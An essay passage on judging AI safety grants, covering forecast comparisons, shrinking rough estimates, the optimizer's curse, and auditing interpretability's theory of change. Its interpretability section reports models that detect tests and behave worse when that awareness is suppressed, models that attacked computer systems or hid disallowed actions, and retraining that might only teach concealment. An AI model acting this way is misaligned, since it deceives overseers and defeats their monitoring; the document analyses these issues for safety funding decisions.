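In August 2026 FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, used it on 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* gives the chance that each project will achieve a chosen outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gives none, part or all of the money requested. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, and they also serve as advertising for the tool.

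FutureSearch asks for the causal effects of the donor's money, much as the survey on nuclear war asked for causal effects. Its tool therefore researches all three funding levels together and considers whether other funders would step in if she declined.

FutureSearch sorted the proposals by the gain from full funding. Dividing each gain by the amount requested gives a very different order, as these seven examples show.

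| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance without and with full funding | Gain in points (rank of 18) | Points per $100,000 (rank of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its campaign statements | $1,000,000 | 39% → 70% | 31 (1st) | 3.1 (6th) |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1,490,000 | 57% → 83% | 26 (2nd) | 1.7 (13th) |
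| Token taxes | An official government document or proceeding cites its memo | $370,000 | 41% → 62% | 21 (4th) | 5.7 (4th) |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2,470,000 | 11% → 27% | 16 (8th) | 0.6 (15th) |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety organisations or researchers adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% → 33% | 11 (11th) | 7.6 (2nd) |
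| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% → 26% | 10 (joint 12th) | 20 (1st) |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% → 81% | 3 (joint 17th) | 1.8 (12th) |

The size of the grant matters too. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, and the remaining $750,000 adds 16, so the first portion adds nearly three times as much per dollar.

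Even the gains per dollar don't show which grant does the most good, because the outcomes are so different. FutureSearch set each target, and a project gains most if its target lies just beyond what it would manage anyway. By the company's count, ControlAI already had between 120 and 130 qualifying parliamentarians. With a target of 140, it would probably have succeeded without the money, so its gain would have been small. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* explains that the Tarbell Center's gain is small for the same reason, since its outcome is close to settled before any money arrives. Extra funding might help it a great deal towards a harder target.

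The donor needs to multiply the gain by how much the outcome would lower the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has estimated that second factor. She may still be able to judge how the two outcomes compare. AI Safety Camp gains about 6.5 times as many points per dollar as ControlAI, so ControlAI is the better buy only if its outcome would lower the risk more than 6.5 times as much as the camp's would. A reader might easily accept that if they think support from 250 parliamentarians could lead to a treaty and two adopted research projects would change little.

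The forecasts cannot be tested until the end of 2028. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, with the same instructions. The agent estimated ControlAI's chance of success without a grant at 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's tool, and GPAI Policy Lab's at 28%, compared with 11%. Their estimates for the third proposal were close, at 25% and 21%.

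FutureSearch says the agent had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters. But the agent found favourable evidence about GPAI Policy Lab that the tool had missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising the EU. The two forecasts for that lab differ by 17 points, more than the 16 points that $2.47 million is supposed to buy. The agent and the tool might still agree on the gains from funding, but FutureSearch didn't publish the agent's estimates of them.

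### A wrong number that looked plausible

Hazem, a first-year university student deciding on a career, built a calculator in April 2026 to compare AI safety research with donating to GiveWell's charities. He multiplied estimates of the risk, the usefulness of research, a newcomer's productivity, the chance that nobody equally good would take the job, and the number of lives at stake. Using inputs he considered very cautious, he estimated that a new researcher would do as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year.

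Hazem used 0.75% for the risk and attributed the figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Nearly six weeks later, a member of the group commented that its published estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than any individual member's forecast. The member also couldn't find the January 2026 forecast that Hazem had cited for the arrival of human-level AI, because Samotsvety had never made one. Hazem apologised and said he had probably failed to check a figure that came up while he was using the AI model Claude to find sources.

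Several readers praised the analysis before anyone noticed the error. The wrong figure, a risk of 0.75%, looked reasonable because it lay between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Readers could have caught the error from the post itself, because Hazem wrote that the whole field might lower the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, depending on how useful its research is, and a risk of 0.75% can't fall by 3 points.

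The correct figure is 33 times higher, which raises the result roughly in proportion, to about $170 million a year. The mistake made AI safety look less valuable, so it didn't undermine Hazem's conclusion that even a sceptic should rate such a career highly. It would have mattered more in a comparison of AI with pandemics, where an input 33 times too low could easily reverse the answer.

The correction also brings the calculator close to Jurkovic's logarithmic model. Hazem assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the existing risk, which is 1.25 percentage points if the risk is 25%. Jurkovic's assumptions imply 1.2 points for each doubling of the workforce. The agreement is mostly coincidence, because Hazem took his 5% from a suggestion in an online comment, Jurkovic picked his 20 points, and one model doubles research effort while the other doubles the workforce.

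Neither model allows for work that does harm. Commenting on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and Yudkowsky said that the hard part is making sure one's impact is positive. Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 8%, so this modest doubt removes only a fifth of the benefit. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the expected reduction is just 1%, and if harm were even slightly more likely than benefit, the whole field would be harmful in expectation.

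### Shrinking a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that the donor shouldn't take her estimate at face value, even if she has checked every source and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. He objects to ranking charities by estimates built from guesses without asking how reliable each estimate is.

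One of his examples is a website that ranks beers by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets only 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews gets 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what you would expect of a beer before reading anything about it.

Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out a more general version for GiveWell. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t, and the new estimate is x with a typical error of e. The adjusted estimate is

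(m/t² + x/e²) / (1/t² + 1/e²),

an average that gives less weight to whichever number is less certain. With a prior of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if its typical error is 1, and to 0.1 if its typical error is 10.

This adjustment can reverse the donor's ranking. Suppose comparable grants avert 5 microdooms on average, with a standard deviation of 10. She estimates that the workshops avert 10 microdooms, give or take 5, and that the treaty work averts 1,000, give or take 1,000. After the adjustment, her estimates are 9 for the workshops and about 5 for the treaty work. Her original estimate for the treaty work is so uncertain that it barely moves the adjusted one away from the average for comparable grants.

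However, this result depends heavily on the bell curve, which treats an effect of 1,000 microdooms as practically impossible from the outset. The effects of grants may instead vary by factors of ten. Suppose the typical grant averts 5 microdooms and one standard deviation is a factor of ten in either direction. If the treaty estimate could also be wrong by a factor of ten, its adjusted value is the geometric mean of 5 and 1,000, or about 71. The workshop estimate has a typical error of only a factor of 1.6, so it stays just under 10. The treaty work is then ahead again, but by a factor of about seven rather than a hundred.

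Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, raised this point in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for some of the cases Karnofsky had in mind. He added that these are arguments against calculating expected value badly, not against choosing the option with the highest expected value.

Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the width of the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease, and assumed that this was better than 95% of charities doing such work. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of them span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span only a factor of 10.

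Karnofsky himself thinks people can rarely use the formula, because nobody knows which past actions a new charity should be compared with. He prefers an openly stated intuition, and trusts a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of reasoning lead to it. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst accepts much of this advice but sees it as ordinary critical thinking rather than a Bayesian adjustment, and worries that the mathematical name suggests a general method where none exists. The proper method needs records of estimated and actual results, which most philanthropists don't have.

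A donor concerned about extinction lacks what she would need to calculate the right discount for the treaty work. But she knows that the shakier of her two estimates needs the larger discount.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Choosing the top entry in a list of estimates creates a further bias, even if each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

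Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a simple case in which every option is worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 will be about 2, so the expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate grows with the number of options.

The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in their original paper. In the corrected results for three options, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the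 time.

If all 18 projects on FutureSearch's list would gain equally from a grant, and the forecast gains had random errors of five points, the top project's forecast would overstate its gain by about nine points. ControlAI's 31 points could well be an overestimate for this reason, although FutureSearch's figures don't show how large the errors are.

An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is overoptimism about the results of the chosen option. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and share the same prior, shrinking them lowers the numbers without changing their order.

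But if some estimates are much rougher than others, picking the option with the highest estimate can mean picking a worse one. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. With nine unreliable labels, one was likely to be far too high.

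A donor comparing many speculative projects with a few well-understood ones faces the same problem, since the speculative ones will often rank highest even if they are no better. She would do well to investigate the top-ranked project most closely before funding it.

### What rough models are still good for

GiveWell still builds cost-effectiveness models, partly to compare programmes and partly to make sure it has considered the relevant issues, but it doesn't rely on them alone. CAIS similarly defended its models as a way to find out what people disagree about and how much those disagreements matter.

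CAIS discounts research by 20% a year, so it values one year of research today as much as about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety research will become 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems will be available to study, would value that year as much as 0.23 years of the later research. The two would disagree about whether to fund students or working scientists, and they might argue for a long time about the merits of particular courses. In the model, this 26-fold difference comes from one number, the annual discount rate, so they can discuss whether today's research will still apply to future systems.

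The donor can also use a model to work out how much the treaty work would have to raise the chance of a treaty to do more good than the workshops. Suppose the workshops reach 20 students, and each has a 1% chance of entering the field only because of them. If each career averts 16 microdooms, the workshops avert about 3. If a treaty would lower the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, the treaty work does more good if it raises the chance of a treaty by more than about one in 31,000.

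She may have no idea whether the treaty work would raise that chance by one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but she doesn't need to decide, because both are above the threshold. It would be more useful to ask whether the work could make a treaty less likely, perhaps by showing governments how easily their rivals could cheat.

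## What does an audit of a theory of change catch?

The donor's last calculation assumed that a treaty would lower the risk by ten percentage points and that her grant might make one more likely. It left out the steps between the grant and the treaty, such as who would read the research and what they would do with it. A theory of change states each step that leads from an action to its final benefit, and an audit checks those steps one at a time.

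### Where the method comes from

Theories of change come from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. In 1995 the sociologist Carol Weiss wrote about programmes that tried to improve schooling, health and employment across a whole neighbourhood. Evaluators could rarely find a comparable neighbourhood without the programme, and the benefits might take years to appear. She proposed that evaluators write down each step by which the organisers expected a programme to work, and collect evidence on every one. In one of her examples, teachers visit their pupils' homes to help the pupils do better at school. If marks don't improve, an evaluator can check whether the teachers made the visits, whether they learned anything about the families, and whether they taught differently afterwards.

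John Mayne, who worked for Canada's auditor general, developed a related method called contribution analysis around 2000. The evaluator sets out the theory of change, gathers evidence for each link and writes an account of how the programme contributed to the result. She then looks for the weakest points in that account, including other possible causes, and collects more evidence on them. This gives her a reasoned case that the programme helped, but usually no estimate of how much.

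Both methods suit a donor who can't compare a world with her grant to a world without it. But evaluators mostly use them on programmes that are already running, where they can see whether the early steps happened. The donor has to audit a grant before she makes it, so she relies on forecasts and on the record of similar projects.

### An audit in five steps

1. Write out the chain from the grant to the fall in risk, with one event per link.
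2. For each link, name the person or organisation that has to act.
3. Give the evidence that they will act, and say what they would do without the grant (the counterfactual).
4. Name an early sign that the link has failed, which the donor could see within a year or two.
5. Look for ways in which each link could raise the risk instead.

The first two steps catch chains with a gap in the middle. "The research will inform policy", for example, leaves out whose policy. A fuller version of the treaty chain might be that researchers design a way to detect hidden data centres, a government agency tests it, negotiators write it into a draft, and governments sign and comply. With a few phone calls, the donor can now ask the agency whether it would run such a test, which could tell her more about the grant than another year of arguing about p(doom).

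*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) proposes a similar check for interpretability, the research that tries to explain what goes on inside AI models. The paper calls a finding actionable only if it guides decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. It also judges findings by how precisely the researchers describe the action and whether anyone has shown that it works. A claim that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on precision.

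Researchers who are excited about a field can overlook the need to audit their theory of change. *Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise for a 2023 workshop where many researchers were already excited about work on model internals. The organisers wanted to help them think through exactly what they were aiming for.

### Research, warning, decision, outcome

One hope for interpretability is that researchers will look inside a powerful model and find signs that it is deceiving its makers, and that the company will then hold the model back and prevent a catastrophe. The table applies four of the audit's questions to this chain.

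| Link | Who must act | What might happen anyway | Early sign of failure | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads to a warning | Researchers, and a company that gives them access to its model | Ordinary testing finds the same problem | The tool misses faults that researchers planted in a test model | The same insight helps companies build stronger models |
| The warning leads to a decision | Managers, or a regulator with power over them | Managers delay the model for another reason | The company has no rule about what a warning should trigger | A clean result reassures managers about a dangerous model |
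| The decision leads to a safer outcome | Engineers who fix the fault, and rival developers | The model would have done little damage | A rival releases a similar model within months | A less careful rival takes the lead |

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists about twenty arguments for how interpretability research could reduce the risk. A small discussion group rated 19 of them. Checking a model for deception came second and auditing a finished model third. Helping regulators write better rules came second to last, and helping rival developers trust one another came last.

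So the group preferred chains that end in a warning to chains that also need somebody to act on it. Nanda asked readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, but the low scores for the longer chains make sense if those chains have more places to fail. In the comments on the longlist, Rohin Shah was more excited about using interpretability during training, because the coordination story needs so many things to go right, though he didn't think researchers had to choose between the two.

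### Can researchers produce the warning?

The best-known critique of the list is Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He thought detecting deception this way was out of reach. He cited a ladder of eight levels of interpretability by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which only the top two levels offer any means of combating deception, and judged that the field had reached level two.

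He also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model might have no plan for seizing power until it sees an opportunity. If that is right, researchers could inspect a dangerous model thoroughly and find no sign of deception.

He argued that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a model, ordinary prompting would probably have revealed it. He also thought monitoring the reasoning that models write down before answering would be far easier than probing their internals.

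That alternative has become less dependable. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability would now add more to safety than it did in 2023 even if its tools had not improved, because the alternative has got worse.

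The tools have improved too, although researchers have lowered their ambitions. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to picking a safety problem and measuring progress on it, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls pragmatic work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model could often tell a test from real use, and it sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of this awareness, so anyone who had read only its answers would have thought it safer than it was.

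Anthropic's team has also shifted towards work likely to help within 18 months. It now investigates real incidents, including cases where models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The company also runs monitors that use text translations of a model's internal activity, but Lindsey reports that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that the translator can hallucinate the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

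The first link therefore looks much stronger than it did in 2023 for explaining misbehaviour after the fact, but the evidence is still weak for warning people about a model that has so far behaved well.

### Will anyone act on it?

In his post about dying with dignity, Yudkowsky predicted that managers would ignore such a warning. In his scenario, they ask what to do about it, and nobody knows, because noticing that a system may be planning to kill you doesn't tell you how to build one that won't. The managers carry on because they can't be certain that the model really has this intention, other companies are close behind, and if the pessimists are right, nothing can save humanity anyway. Soon, he writes, the "troublesome error signal will vanish".

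He doesn't explain how it vanishes. Perhaps engineers retrain the model until the detector stops reacting, which might remove the deception or only teach the model to hide it.

A donor can address at least two of the managers' reasons. She could pay for work on what evidence should stop a release, so that a company can commit to a rule before it has a product at stake. She could also support a law or treaty that binds the rivals. The third reason is fatalism, which also makes her own grants look useless.

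Orgad and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer objected that the work was not actionable enough. Most methods also require direct access to a model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep secret for their most powerful models, so the people best placed to give the warning often work for the company that would have to act on it.

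On the other side, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. Managers at a leading company can evidently hold back a product while rivals are close behind. The donor should raise her estimate for this link, but by less than the headline suggests. The stated reason is the general pace of development, so the pause doesn't show that a finding from inside one model would have had the same effect. A company can also pause general release and still train a model or use it internally.

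### Would the decision help?

If a company heeds the warning, it may only delay the danger until a rival builds a similar model. The delay is valuable if somebody uses it to fix the fault or agree on rules. Charbel-Raphaël adds that many routes to catastrophe involve no deception, and that people fully understand how atomic bombs work but still aren't safe from them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the research produces a true warning that other methods would have missed, a 25% chance that managers then change their plans, and a 4% chance that the change prevents a catastrophe. Multiplying these invented figures shows that the whole research effort lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Persuading companies to commit to a rule might raise the chance that managers change their plans to 50%, which would help as much as doubling the chance of a warning.

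In 2023, at least, new researchers were mostly working on the first link. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at one AI safety training programme were about interpretability. Anyone who audits the whole chain can see that something other than a shortage of warnings may be holding it back.

### Sorting organisations is easier than ranking them

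In 2025, somebody at Manifund, a platform for crowdfunding charitable projects, spent about 20 hours trying to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* set out to estimate the cost-effectiveness of extra donations to more than 50 organisations, but ended up with a way of sorting them.

The author divided organisations by theory of change, finding this more useful than the usual division into technical and governance work. "Guarding" means making sure that companies develop or release a model only when it is safe. This includes both technical tests and campaigns for a pause. "Robustness" means making the models themselves safe enough to pass such checks, or to operate safely without them. "Facilitating" means supporting the other two kinds of work. The author also separated out groups that focus on superintelligent systems, since methods that work on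 today's models may fail on much more capable ones.

This sorting groups organisations that look different but depend on the same events. For example, a laboratory that tests models and a group that lobbies for a pause both need someone with the power to stop a release. The sorting also shows how different kinds of work can support each other. Guarding may give robustness work more time, which may in turn make guarding more effective.

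Narrowing the search to robustness work on superintelligence left 13 organisations, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The author was "pretty unsure" how to rank those six. Often the only information about a small organisation was its own appeal for money and the fact that larger funders hadn't supported it. Those funders rarely explained their decisions, so a donor couldn't tell whether they had rejected the organisation for a good reason or had never received an application.

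More time might have solved part of that problem, but a theory of change describes only how a project could work. Two organisations can plan the same chain of steps and differ a hundredfold in their chance of completing it. The author's preference for robustness also depended on beliefs that other donors may not share, such as the fear that guarding alone would fail if AI capabilities surged.

The post proposed that experts leave quick anonymous reactions to each project, such as "Right idea, wrong team" and "Accelerates capabilities at least as much as alignment". These would be more useful than a score out of ten, because a donor who read the first would know to look for another team with the same plan, and one who read the second would learn that the plan itself may do harm.

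### Does multiplying the steps understate success?

An auditor can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps with a 70% chance each give less than 3% overall. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks the method had three faults.

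When people estimate the probability of each stage, they forget to assume success at all the earlier ones. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook other ways of reaching the same result.

The first fault can cause a very large error. Suppose an interpretability warning helps only if a company runs the check, reports the result to its managers, delays the model and fixes the problem properly. One company in five is careful and has a 90% chance of taking each step. The rest are careless and have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 26%, and multiplying the four averages gives less than 0.5%. But a careful company completes all four steps 66% of the time, so the true chance for a company picked at random is about 13%, almost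 30 times higher.

The usual reply is that people who don't list the steps make the opposite mistake. A plan sounds plausible as a single story, and they forget how many people have to cooperate. Yudkowsky's own scene with the managers is persuasive because it adds a step that enthusiasts for interpretability may have skipped. I agree that the steps need listing, but that doesn't justify careless multiplication. The donor should estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, multiply these probabilities, and compare the result with her overall impression. If there is a large gap, she should try to explain it.

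She should also combine the chances of the alternative routes. Looking back on his list, Nanda thought it better to have several theories of impact in mind than to plan backwards from one specific, fragile chain. But the routes may depend on the same step. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give nearly a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten need the same decision by managers, and that decision is 2% likely, the chance that any succeeds can't exceed 2%.

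Some researchers object to auditing basic science at all. Richard Ngo replied to Charbel-Raphaël that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point by imagining Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. This is a good reason not to demand a complete theory of change from every scientist. But it applies equally to every branch of science, including research that makes AI more dangerous, so a donor can't use it to choose which project to fund.

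*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes the more useful reply that a blanket critique has to show that the research brings no noticeable gain in the vast majority of possible worlds. Even if a critic showed this, the research would still help in a few worlds, and a grantmaker who thinks survival is 5% likely already expects most of the value of her grants to come from a few worlds.

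### When a small chance of harm cancels the gain

The fifth step of the audit matters most for grants with small benefits. The donor thinks the workshops would avert 10 microdooms. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that one of the students later speeds up AI development enough to raise the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, the expected harm is also 10 microdooms and cancels the benefit. The treaty work would avert 1,000 microdooms, so the chance of the same harm would have to be one in ten to cancel its benefit.

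*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* lists several ways interpretability could do harm. Researchers who have explained a small part of a model may think they understand the whole. A company may point to its safety team to make its other work look responsible. Discoveries about how models work have already helped people design better ones. The post concludes that a theory of impact must explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, rather than only list the benefits.

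Stories about harm need the same audit, however. A workshop that influences nobody can't speed up AI development either. Let q be the chance that a grant has any influence, a the chance that its influence is good, G the size of the possible benefit and H the size of the possible harm. The expected effect is

q(aG − (1 − a)H).

The sign of this doesn't depend on q. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, for example, the grant is worth considering only if a is above 75%. So saying that a dangerous project will probably have no effect doesn't excuse it, but a grant also shouldn't be condemned just because it could do harm.

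A very high baseline risk limits how much worse things can get. At the donor's 5% chance of survival, gaining one bit adds 4.5 percentage points, while losing one bit subtracts only 2.4. A project with equal chances of either therefore raises the chance of survival by about one point on average, and such a gamble is worthwhile if it has more than about a 35% chance of helping. At a 50% chance of survival, the equal-chance project's potential gain and loss would cancel.

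This is the sound part of "we're doomed anyway, so we may as well try it". But if Yudkowsky is right that desperate schemes usually do harm, the chance that such a scheme helps may be well below 35%. If the donor took the same gamble at 20%, humanity's remaining chance would fall by about one percentage point, or a fifth.

He also describes harms that desperate people overlook. If they panic in public, everyone who shares their forecast becomes less credible. If they lie to keep others calm, people stop believing anyone who means well. He compares overlooking these harms to robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people immediately think of the effects on banking and trust, while others see only that the poor would have money. He tells the second group to stop reasoning about expected utility altogether. An audit is a gentler remedy that has them look for the other consequences before they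 act.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that safety work can do harm even when it does what its designers intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so you would do her a favour by refusing.

The three philosophers think AI may be in the same position, and their argument has four premises. The first is that a safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a safety failure. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that you shouldn't do something if you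 expect it to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that we should not provide the safety measures.

Suppose an AI system will soon fail and kill 10,000 people unless a safety measure is adopted. With the measure, the first failure would come later but kill a million. To break even on expected deaths, the measure would also have to prevent that later failure 99% of the time.

Optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three replies. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect protection takes precision while destruction doesn't, and that even if safety and danger are evenly matched, chance will sometimes put danger ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, so that the later Luthor first gets the upper hand, the worse the disaster.

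This seems to prove less than they need. If AI is a one-time danger rather than a permanent one, protection only has to hold until the danger passes, and it doesn't have to be perfect.

Mitigators want to make the fall less damaging, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that mitigation can keep up with more powerful AI, but they accept that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would help her climb higher and also give her something to grab if she falls, so they could be a good idea overall.

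Holists look at everything that happens, not just the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will be much bigger, but you will still have saved 2,000 lives. The philosophers agree that you should save the village, but point out that the case assumes the later attacks will happen whatever you do. If the loss of the village might lead people to protect the town, saving the village is less clearly right.

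The argument therefore depends on whether a small disaster would make developers stop. If an early accident had a 1% chance of causing a lasting halt that removed the donor's 95% risk, it would lower that risk by 0.95 percentage points. To reduce the risk overall, a measure that prevented the accident would need to lower it by more than that in other ways. But nobody knows the real chance, and people might learn more from a larger failure than from a small one. They can also learn without a disaster, from near misses or from an interpretability team's report on why a model attacked a computer system.

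A reader who had skimmed the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objected that it overlooks a halt to AI development, the main measure that people like Yudkowsky argue for. A halt keeps the climber near the ground. The paper's argument wouldn't apply to the treaty grant if the grant led to a halt, but a treaty that merely made powerful AI look safe could attract more investment and speed up the climb. Interpretability can act as chalk if companies use it to release stronger models sooner, or as a handle if it helps them notice a failure and shut the model down. The student workshops could do either, depending on where the students go to work.

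## Is it easier to rank actions side by side than to score each alone?

An audit can show the donor how each of her grants might fail, but she still has to choose between them. She could score each grant on its own and fund the one with the higher score, or she could compare them side by side. Both methods should pick the same grant, but in experiments people often rate one option higher when they see each alone and prefer the other when they see both.

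### Ten programs or seventy

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee, one of the two psychologists behind the panda study, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but averaged 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and the rest saw one, and all of them said what salary they would pay. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average salaries.

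| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 10 KY programs was a lot, so those who saw one candidate judged mostly by the grade. Students who saw both could tell that one candidate had seven times as much experience. The $2,000 gap in the first row could be chance, but the difference between the rows is too large to be. Hsee concluded that an attribute that is hard to judge alone matters more when people see the options together, and he called this the evaluability hypothesis.

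A fall in risk of a tenth of a percentage point, like 10 KY programs, is hard to judge on its own, because few people know whether that is a lot for a grant to achieve. They can more easily judge how well an application is written or how famous the applicant's university is, so a donor who considers one application a month will probably be swayed by those.

In a more extreme case, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. People who saw both valued the 8 ounces more. The cut from 95% to 94.9% resembles the underfilled cup, because most of the risk remains.

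Knowing the range of possible values can also make a single option easier to judge. In another experiment, 294 students rated an applicant's potential from her score on an unfamiliar exam. With no other information, the average rating was 5.1 out of 10 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Other students, who knew only that the average score was 1,250, rated 1,100 and 1,200 about the same, and gave 1,300 and 1,400 similar ratings that were much higher. So it would help the donor to know the usual range of effects, even from rough estimates in microdooms.

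### Officials with a calculator

Hsee's participants were students with no experience of hiring programmers. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involve evidence about public programmes. Each official judged six imaginary programmes and picked the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, with options ranging from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

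The descriptions gave the number of people a programme would reach and how long its effects would last. They also showed whether the programme had achieved its final goal or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement, and how often that step led to the goal. Multiplying these figures gives the person-years of benefit, which differed by a factor of up to 1,000 between versions of a programme.

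The researchers measured officials' sensitivity to impact as an elasticity e, where the value an official puts on a programme is proportional to its impact raised to the power e. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the impact would double the value. When officials saw one programme at a time, e was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 100 times the impact about 4.6 times as much (100^0.33).

Toma and Bell tried two aids. One showed two versions of the same programme on a single page. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, using only numbers the officials already had. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 500 Americans, who also tried both aids together.

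| Display | Elasticity, officials | Valuation of 100 times the impact | Elasticity, public | Valuation of 100 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 4.6 times | 0.21 | 2.6 times |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 11 times | 0.38 | 6 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 15 times | 0.46 | 8 times |
| Both aids | Not tested | Not tested | 0.60 | 16 times |

These are large improvements, although even the best is far below 100. The choices were hypothetical, and only 13% of the invited officials took part. But the same people judged programmes with and without the aids, so their unusual interest in evidence can't explain the difference.

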